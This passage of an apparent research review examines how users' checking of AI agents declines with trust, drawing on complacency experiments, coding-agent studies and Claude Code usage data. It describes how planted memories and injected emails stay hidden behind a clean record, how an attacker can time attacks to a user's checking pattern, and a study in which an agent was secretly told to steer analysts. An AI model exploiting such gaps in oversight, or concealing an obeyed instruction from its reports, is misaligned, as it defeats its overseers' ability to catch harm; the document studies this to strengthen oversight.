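Eight participants followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it, which leaves three who followed none. The paper also reports that participants completed 16 of the 30 manipulated tasks using the bad advice. These counts are hard to reconcile, because eight people with two tasks each would already account for all 16, and at least one other participant also followed the advice on one task, opening the firewall ports but encrypting the drive against the chatbot's advice. Whichever count is right, participants followed the bad advice in at least half of the manipulated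 tasks.

After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions had been, and Lit and colleagues sorted the answers into trust and distrust.

| Topic | Harmful advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open extra ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Choose something very short or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
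| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Disable it or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |

Trust fell after the chatbot switched from sound advice to bad advice. Participants trusted it in 34 of 42 classified ratings before the switch and in 11 of 28 after. But many people followed advice they distrusted. The gap between trust and behaviour may be wider than measured, because the researchers relied partly on participants' actions to decide whether middling ratings counted as trust.

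Participants' reasons help explain this. One had never configured a firewall and had no other guidance, so they followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another said they disliked AI but still opened the ports. When people did trust the harmful advice, it often matched an idea that sounded sensible, such as that two antivirus programs protect a computer better than one. Most rejected the advice to disable the screen lock because they could see the risk without technical knowledge.

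Participants also judged the chatbot by how well it guided them through Windows. One refused to disable the screen lock but still raised their trust rating from two to three, apparently because the chatbot correctly showed them where to find the setting. Another lost all trust after trying to apply its directions in the wrong program. Lit and colleagues conclude that people confuse accurate directions with good advice. Agents may make this confusion worse, because an agent that finds the right menus and fills in the right boxes looks competent at every step, even when its actions help an attacker.

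With only 15 participants, the study is too small to show how common this behaviour is. If eight of 15 people follow all the bad advice, the 95% confidence interval for the share in a larger population runs from about 27% to 79%. Five or six people per topic are too few to rank the topics. The setting also encouraged compliance, since participants were instructed to act on the chatbot's advice and could not look anything up.

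The study also cannot show that the three good tasks made people more compliant. Everyone received the sound advice first, so no comparison group used the harmful chatbot from the start, and Lit and colleagues saw no apparent link between the order of the tasks and trust in the bad advice. The study was small, but it does show that people can act on advice they do not believe, as several participants did. Making users less trusting may therefore do little to help those who have no other way to finish the task.

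### Why a clean record is weak evidence about attacks

Suppose an agent has completed 150 steps without a mistake. If it normally got 5% of its steps wrong, the chance of such a run would be 0.95 to the power of 150, or about 1 in 2,200. Its user can safely conclude that the agent makes ordinary mistakes on fewer than 5% of its steps.

The same record is almost useless for detecting a planted memory. The false note about a supplier's bank details, for example, affects what the agent does only when that supplier sends an invoice. Until then, a compromised agent and a sound one produce the same 150 clean steps. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations favours neither, so a user who began by thinking there was a 2% chance of a planted note should still think so after step 150.

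An agent's clean record is a poor guide to how it will handle an injected email, because the attacker chooses the message and when to send it, so past messages are not a fair sample. An attack can also violate two of the assumptions in Guo and Yang's model, that the agent's ability is constant and that the person can see the result immediately after each task.

The second assumption matters because people can only count the failures they notice. If a user overlooks an attack after 150 clean steps, they count it as another success, and their trust under the formula rises slightly, from 151/152 to 152/153. *Under pressure* offers some support for this from a simulated automated car. A ransomware message, which nobody could overlook, reduced drivers' trust more than a silent failure of the turn signals. Ransomware is also more alarming than a failed turn signal, so visibility may explain only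 part of the difference.

People can also see signs of deception without concluding that they are being deceived. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages for seven days with a human partner and with a language model posing as a human, and they ended up trusting the model more. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a language model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They evidently had enough information to tell the two apart, but most had not used it to do so until they were given a reason.

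A clean record would be better evidence if the agent had faced many attacks and resisted them. Developers' tests provide this kind of evidence because the testers know how many attacks they launched. A user who sees only finished work can't tell whether the agent has resisted a hundred attacks or never faced one. An agent could help by reporting the suspicious instructions it ignored, but a compromised agent could leave out the one it obeyed.

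## Why people look less closely at work they trust

A user who hands their email to an agent usually does something else while it works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. One would give an agent a prompt, do something else, and come back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

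Automation researchers explain complacency largely by competition for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, and the review proposed a single attention-based model of both.

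### How attention moves away

Suppose the email user is also writing a report. At first they read every reply the agent drafts, and they can see that this is delaying the report. They find no problems, because the replies are fine, so they start to skim. Nothing goes wrong, and after a while they open only the replies to important clients, without ever having decided to trust the agent blindly.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a feedback loop between trust and checking. When an automated aid gives correct advice, people trust it more and put less effort into checking it. If nothing bad happens, they are rewarded for the reduced effort and may check even less. Noticing a failure starts the opposite process.

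Moving attention away from work they trust can also help people do their other tasks better. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 young adults did three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four gauges for abnormal readings, and moving fuel between tanks. They steered more accurately and responded faster to the gauges when a computer took over one of their other tasks for ten minutes. The improvement in fuel management was not statistically significant.

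The computer occasionally made small mistakes, such as letting the target drift. Participants later reported noticing 50% of these when the computer was steering, 40% when it watched the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. These percentages are rough, because participants reported from memory and only six people had each task automated. But the experiment does show a trade-off, since people did better at the tasks they still did themselves and missed many of the computer's mistakes.

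### Constant and changing reliability

In the second experiment in that report, 24 adults steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted out of its normal range. Usually the computer detected the problem, turned on a red light and fixed it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but also warned them that the computer was not fully reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

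For some participants, the computer's performance never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of this group and 9 for the other half. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and 9. Both groups had an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block left to catch, so neither had more practice overall.

The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After the fourth block, people whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose computer's reliability was constant. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people used to constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

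Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device always behaves the same way. More surprisingly, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions did no better than people whose computer missed 2. This suggests that predictability can dull attention even when the automation is poor. But the result conflicts with the experiment described earlier, in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable. Each of these subgroups also had only about six people, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

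*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the fuller version, with two experiments and 40 participants. Again, people detected substantially fewer failures when the computer's reliability was constant than when it varied, this time after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. They had similar grounds for trusting the computer then, so trust seems to have stopped people from looking only when they also had other tasks.

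The results of a laboratory study are hard to apply to someone at work, because a participant whose only job is to supervise an agent will probably catch more than a user who delegated the task so they could do something else.

### When looking less is reasonable

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor machines, objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page by an aviation safety consultancy, quotes him and Toshiyuki Inagaki as writing in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone watching several things can look at each only part of the time, so they will miss some brief signals even with the best possible schedule. A missed signal therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked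 less often.

In the gauge task, each malfunction lasted 10 seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch about half. To catch more, they would have to glance more often, which would leave less time for steering. Whether they should do so depends on how serious a missed malfunction is compared with a steering error.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's work. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains a fault, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss this would prevent and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making if

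*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a one-minute check finds half of these faults, and each fault takes five hours to fix. Checking a reply then saves nine seconds on average, less than the minute it takes. If each fault took 100 hours to fix, the check would save three minutes on average and be worth making. A user who skips the check in the first case has made a reasonable choice, even if that reply turns out to contain a fault.

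This calculation is much harder when attacks are possible, because the user can't estimate *p* from the agent's clean record. They may check far too little without being careless in the ordinary sense.

Moray's objection weakens the gauge experiments but doesn't refute them. The researchers recorded what people detected, so they could not say directly how often people looked. But people whose computer varied in reliability caught more failures without doing significantly worse at steering or fuel management, which suggests that the others could have looked more often without neglecting those tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a similar simulation. The best way to divide attention in that model was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to earlier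 data, the model indicated that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that carried higher penalties than other people's monitoring, at least part of the time. This supports the charge of complacency in Moray's strict sense, provided that the model's penalties match what the participants were trying to achieve.

### Looking without taking it in

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking more directly. In its simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, an automated aid diagnosed faults and offered to repair them. Each reading needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until the person clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers could count how many of the necessary readings a person opened before accepting the aid's advice. This gives a standard of the kind Moray asked for, although opening every reading may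 not be the best use of a busy person's time.

Reichenbach and colleagues report that in their group's earlier experiments, between 20% and 75% of participants followed an aid's wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. They had generally checked less than the participants who caught the mistake. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. But up to half of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to tell that it was wrong.

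To find out why, they trained 88 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand and admitted only those who passed a test. They warned the students to always verify the aid's advice. The students also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon about twice a minute. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half the students had seen it make a mistake at the start.

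| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier mistake | Followed it, after an earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing an early mistake reduced the overall error rate from about 20% to 5%. It also made students check slightly more, and this effect lasted. In the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen a mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

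This experiment shows the effect of a failure much better than it shows people gradually growing careless after repeated success. Students who had not seen the aid make a mistake trusted it more over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of readings they opened did not fall significantly, and 20 correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors than five. Perhaps carelessness develops over weeks, or the warnings prevented it.

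Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, four seemed to have checked the readings with little or no awareness of the results. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, in which a person keeps checking out of routine but stops thinking about the results. They also suggest that someone may understand the contradictory reading and dismiss it, but at most one student fits that description.

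Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is. Still, the finding matters for any product that records whether a user opened a log or scrolled to the end of a plan, because a user could do both without taking in the contents of either.

People may also become careful only about the part of a system that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and told the rest only that failures could occur. The first group later watched for missed alarms better and missed fewer problems, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses more carefully and followed wrong ones just as often. Similarly, a user whose agent once forgot to send a reply might start counting the replies without reading them any more closely.

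### Programmers and an agent with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct for one function, had an obvious defect for another, and had a silent defect for the third. An obvious defect made the supplied tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. A silent defect triggered no error message or failed test.

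Participants had to pass these tests before moving on, but were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded bodily signals such as heart activity. After each task, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the second round.

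Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out people who attend several classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
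| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put waiting-list requests in order | Keeps a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capital and small letters as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

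Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they resolved the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. After they learned their results between rounds, average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

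Participants judged their own effort somewhat more accurately. They rated how thoroughly they had checked at 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. However, participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect may itself make someone feel thorough.

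Participants also spent much longer on the tasks they resolved, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they missed. Some of the extra time must have come after they found the defect, because they then had to fix it and test the fix. They were not typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on missed ones. They may have been reading and thinking, as Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, or waiting for the agent to finish a correction.

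The eye recordings did not reliably separate success from failure. Across all participants, people moved their eyes less often when they resolved a defect. Among the 16 who resolved one defect and missed another, the rate of eye movements did not differ between the two outcomes, and they paused their gaze slightly more often when they succeeded. These measures don't show whether someone looked at the faulty line, which would be a better test of looking without seeing. The watch's measurements of heart activity and breathing did not distinguish the outcomes either.

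### Where the checking broke down

People can be inattentive even when they do some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each unsuccessful attempt ended, and found that participants accepted the code as soon as the tests passed in only six of the 71 tasks. In the other 65, they did something more, such as rereading the requirements, running an example or asking the agent a question.

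| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible problem, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Total missed | 43 |

The billing task shows why general checks fail. The agent's code ignored refunds, but rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing cancelled charges might not expose the fault. To find it, a person had to either read the code or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

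In more than half of the missed tasks, people checked the work in ways that could reveal little. One participant said that after running the tests and seeing them pass, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. By contrast, a participant who caught the capital-letters defect had noticed that the supplied example never tested that requirement. The five tasks in which people produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it look more like the Berlin students' errors, although the researchers could not tell whether these programmers had stopped paying attention or had misunderstood what they saw.

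The second round supports this distinction between how much people check and what they check for. Participants went beyond the supplied tests about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of the time), but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Several had learned from the results that something could be wrong, and one said they suspected "a trap in the questions". But they had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group that didn't see the results, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from suspicion and how much from practice.

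The defects that the researchers planted were ordinary programming mistakes rather than attacks, and each broke a requirement stated in the task description. An attack could be harder to find, because an attacker might have the agent add something that the requirements don't mention, which a programmer could miss even after testing every requirement. The participants also faced an unusually bad agent, whose first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, and anyone who thought to try the right example would have seen several of the defects. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt low stakes and that they would check more when it mattered.

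### After a visible failure

Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said an obvious failure could bring their attention back. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether this alertness carries over to the next task.

Overall, a visible failure did not seem to make participants more likely to resolve silent defects. They resolved 40% of those that came after the visible failure in the same round and 39% of those that came before it. But the timing may matter, because participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

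Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that renewed attention fades quickly, but they call the evidence suggestive because only six people had the intervening task. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, 1 success in 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but six people could easily differ from the rest in skill. The counts also add up to one fewer than the 14 successes needed for the 40% overall rate. The missing success probably belongs to the group that encountered the silent defect immediately, since 13 of 24 would match the paper's statistical test.

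Fading alertness also doesn't explain, by itself, why the rate was only 9% after an intervening correct task. If alertness simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, where it stood before the visible failure. A correct result might reassure people so much that they check less well than they did at first, but chance seems at least as likely with a group this small. The Berlin experiment also suggests that alertness can last, because a single early mistake improved checking for two hours. Those students may have found it easier to stay careful because they had been told to verify every diagnosis and knew exactly which readings to open.

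### Skill and experience with agents

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But the trend makes sense given where checking fell short, because someone who knows how such code usually fails has a better idea of what to test. The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident.

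Participants who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful than those who rarely did. People who use an agent regularly may learn how to get work out of it but not how to find its mistakes, especially since they never find out about the silent defects they miss.

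## How checking gives way to acceptance

The email user who gradually stops opening replies may be slipping into a habit or sensibly saving time. Li and colleagues take the first view, describing users who find an agent useful, then check only part of its work, and finally leave the judgement to it. Checking should decline either way, but a user who is sensibly saving time should still check work that is likely to be wrong or in which a mistake would be serious, while a user acting from habit would let that work through too.

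### Six thinking patterns and a proposed sequence

Li and colleagues ran their experiment in HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with agents, mailboxes and documents. They used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thinking that they believe make people easier to deceive.

| Pattern | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | Concentrates on finishing the task and has no attention left for security |
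| Partial verification | Checks the first few things the agent does and, if they are right, trusts the rest |
| Utility override | Sets security worries aside because the agent is so useful |
| Transparency preference | Takes a security warning as a sign of a good system and trusts it more |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent that performs well is also safe, and leaves the judgement to it |
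| Vigilance degradation | Becomes less careful after good experiences |

They argue that the patterns reinforce one another in a predictable order, which they call the "cognitive escalation effect". It begins with utility override, when people discover how much the agent can do for them. As results keep turning out well, people move to partial verification, checking less as their trust grows. It ends in algorithmic adherence, when people stop judging the work themselves.

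The researchers pieced this sequence together from participants' comments rather than observing it. Each participant did three tasks in a single session of about 40 minutes, so nobody had weeks to move from one step to the next. Some may have arrived with the attitudes they described. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a snapshot and call for research that follows users over weeks or months.

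Vigilance degradation, the only pattern that describes a change over time, is not one of the three named steps. In one example, a teacher said they used to think AI needed double- or triple-checking, "but this was just fine". The teacher may have grown careless, or may have corrected a view that was too pessimistic.

The experiment allows a rough test of whether regular use makes people less careful. Frequent users of AI noticed 7.95% of attacks, compared with 10.26% for people who used AI less often. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, since only 39 of the 303 participants were less frequent users.

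People can also give up their own judgement quickly. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the task as evaluating a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random.

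Analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. When the agent argued against a view they had already stated, they switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

The researchers assigned the preferences at random, so this is strong evidence that an agent can steer experts within one task. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because both options were defensible and an analyst lost little by accepting the agent's preference. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numerical results. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something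 else.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

The earlier rule, that a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, also shows when to stop checking. Suppose a check takes one minute (*c*), finds half of all faults (*d*), and saves 300 minutes whenever it finds one (*L*). These numbers are invented, and the calculations here and in the attacker's case below are only illustrations.

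Checking is then worthwhile as long as *p* is above 1 / (0.5 × 300), or 1 in 150. Under the Beta formula for learned trust, a user who starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure estimates the chance of a fault at 1 / (*s* + 2) after *s* clean steps. That estimate falls to 1 in 150 after 148 clean steps. At eight replies a morning, the email user would reach that point on the nineteenth morning.

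The answer depends heavily on the costs and on the user's skill.

| Time per check | Time saved per fault found | Share of faults a check finds | Checking pays while *p* is above | Clean steps until it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 50% | 1 in 150 | 148 |
| 1 minute | 50 hours | 50% | 1 in 1,500 | 1,498 |
| 5 minutes | 5 hours | 50% | 1 in 30 | 28 |
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 5% | 1 in 15 | 13 |

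Someone who stops reading routine replies after a month could therefore be behaving sensibly, but should keep reading contracts for much longer. The rule also makes partial verification seem more reasonable, since checking some of the work is a normal way to control quality. Checking only the first few items is risky, however, because an attacker's message may arrive later.

The figure of 148 is probably too low, though, because it treats a check that finds nothing as proof that the reply was fine. If checks miss half of all faults, a clean record shows only how often checks find a fault, which is *p* × *d*. Checking is worthwhile while *p* × *d* is above *c* / *L*, or 1 in 300, and under the same formula it takes 298 clean checks for the estimate to fall to that level.

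When users stop checking an agent's work, their estimate of its reliability stops changing, even if the developer later replaces the model behind the agent. An occasional check can therefore be useful beyond the faults it finds, because it shows whether the old estimate still holds. The simple rule leaves out this benefit.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

If a user checks 148 steps and then stops, an attacker who knows or guesses this rule can wait until step 149 to attack. The user's best defence is to check at random. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game.

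Suppose the user checks a share *x* of the agent's steps and the attacker targets a share *y* of them. The attacker gains *G* from a successful attack and loses *K* when caught, perhaps by losing an account or having to find a new method. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

Consider the user first. A check costs *c* and saves *y* × *d* × *L* on average. If the saving were larger than the cost, the user would check everything, and if it were smaller, the user would check nothing. They are willing to check some steps and skip others only if the two are equal, which gives

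*y* = *c* / (*d* × *L*)

With the earlier numbers, the attacker strikes on 1 step in 150.

The attacker is caught with probability *x* × *d* and succeeds otherwise. They are willing to strike on some steps and hold back on others only if their expected gain, (1 − *xd*) × *G*, equals their expected loss, *xd* × *K*. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *K*))

If getting caught costs the attacker three times what a success brings, the user checks half of the steps.

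Each side's behaviour depends on the other's stakes. Halving the cost of a check would halve the rate of attacks, to 1 in 300, but the user would still check half the steps. Doubling the attacker's loss would let the user check less often, at about 29% of steps, but attacks would be just as common.

This equilibrium breaks down when attackers risk almost nothing. If a check finds only half of the attacks, even checking every step deters an attacker only if *K* is at least as large as *G*. An attacker who hides instructions in a mass email risks little more than a throwaway address. If *K* is zero, the user would have to check 200% of the steps, which is impossible. The attacker's best choice is then to attack every time, however careful the user is.

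In practice, attackers can reach only part of what an agent reads, and many of their attempts fail. These limits affect how often attacks succeed more than any fear of getting caught does. In the hacking competition described earlier, between 0.5% and 8.5% of injection attempts succeeded. If one message in ten were hostile, which is only a guess, the chance that any one message carried a successful attack would be between 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 118. The break-even point of 1 in 150 falls within that range, so even a user who knew all of this could not tell whether checking was worth the minute it takes.

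### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed real-world use of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user turned this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests this reflects "some form of active monitoring".

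Other evidence is consistent with users changing how they check an agent's work. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred to check in at key milestones. Later figures from Anthropic, reported in the Japanese trade press in ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, show that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than a fault the user found, but people who reject that many plans are evidently reading them.

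It is less clear that the interruptions show vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was suspicious behavior by the agent. The list is not exhaustive, and some corrections may have concerned dangerous actions, but a person can interrupt often without watching for attacks.

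The rate per turn could also rise because turns got longer. If experienced users gave the agent work that took 1.8 times as long, the share of turns they interrupted would rise from 5% to 9% even if they interrupted no more often per minute. Anthropic mentions harder tasks as a possible explanation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the same figures, saying in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

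Anthropic's later accounts of the product are also less reassuring. A month after the autonomy study, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and described an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a later test, people also became less likely to notice a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. If many people were already approving prompts by reflex, those who switched to auto-approval may have given up little real scrutiny.

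### What selection among users could explain

The autonomy study compares people at different levels of experience, so part of the increase in auto-approval may come from which users stay. Suppose that out of 1,000 new users, 200 always use auto-approval, 800 never do, and none of them ever change their habits. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second reach 750 sessions, 140 people remain, and 60 of them use auto-approval. The rate has risen from 20% to 43%, although nobody has come to trust the agent more.

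Such a difference is plausible because the most experienced users were unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who work that way may have disliked approval prompts from the start. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust grew steadily, but the curve would look the same if more cautious users gradually left.

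The default setting may also explain some of the rise, since new users had to approve every action until they found the setting and changed it. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a classifier screens the agent's actions instead of the user, the default on several plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that users approved 97% of prompts and acknowledged that manual review "can become habitual". A user who no longer approves each action may now just have kept the default.

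Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fits the cost-benefit account, because a better agent needs less correction. On the company's public API, however, people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The lower figure for complex tasks doesn't prove neglect, since approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, but it is not what one would expect if people saved their attention for the most difficult work.

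### Reviewers followed over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the selection problem by comparing the same people at different times. It studied 400 reviewers of public software projects who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed code changes, from AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months.

The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' proposals in the first half of their reviewing period and 36.8% in the second. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

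Reviewers in these projects became more lenient only toward agents. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agents' proposals and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's proposals had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents'. Agents' proposals had hardly changed in size, so easier work does not seem to explain the shift, at least if size is a fair guide to difficulty.

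Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than well-founded trust. They reason that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, whereas these reviewers also commented less. This inference seems too strong. Under the *p* × *d* × *L* rule, reviewers with good reason to expect fewer faults should inspect less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because if the agents' code improved, even reviewers who read every line would approve more and comment less.

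The code may well have improved, since the agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality. They found that a reviewer's experience explained the rise better than the passage of time did, but the two are difficult to separate because they increase together for any one person. The median wait before someone reviewed a proposal also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this does not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

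So the same people became more accepting of agents' work, which neither Li and colleagues' comments nor the Claude Code figures could establish. Researchers would need to count the faults in the work they accepted to tell whether they became too accepting.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

A person can check one part of an agent's work closely and approve another with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Approving just one harmless type this way was enough to count, so these developers were not necessarily reckless. But an action can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace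 in the code, so even a more careful code review would not reveal it.

The survey also found that the freedom developers gave an agent varied much more between developers than between activities. If people matched their checks to the risk, that freedom should depend strongly on the activity. The finding suggests that autonomy is partly a matter of personal style, which makes the selection explanation for the Claude Code figures more credible.

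Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't make them careful, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of prompts. These findings rest on developers' own accounts at a single point in time, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones.

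When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. These requests make sense under the cost-benefit account, because limits and a way to undo mistakes reduce the loss from a missed fault, and visible actions make faults easier to find.

### Oversight that is good enough

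*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes what experienced developers do instead of checking everything, based on interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss their work.

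These developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They set limits on what it could do, agreed a plan with it and divided large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and those who did look tended to skim. The researchers suggest that small tasks made watching less necessary because the agent finished quickly and the developer could then review the result. This differs from Anthropic's description of experienced users as actively monitoring their agents, although the interviews took place earlier and involved few people.

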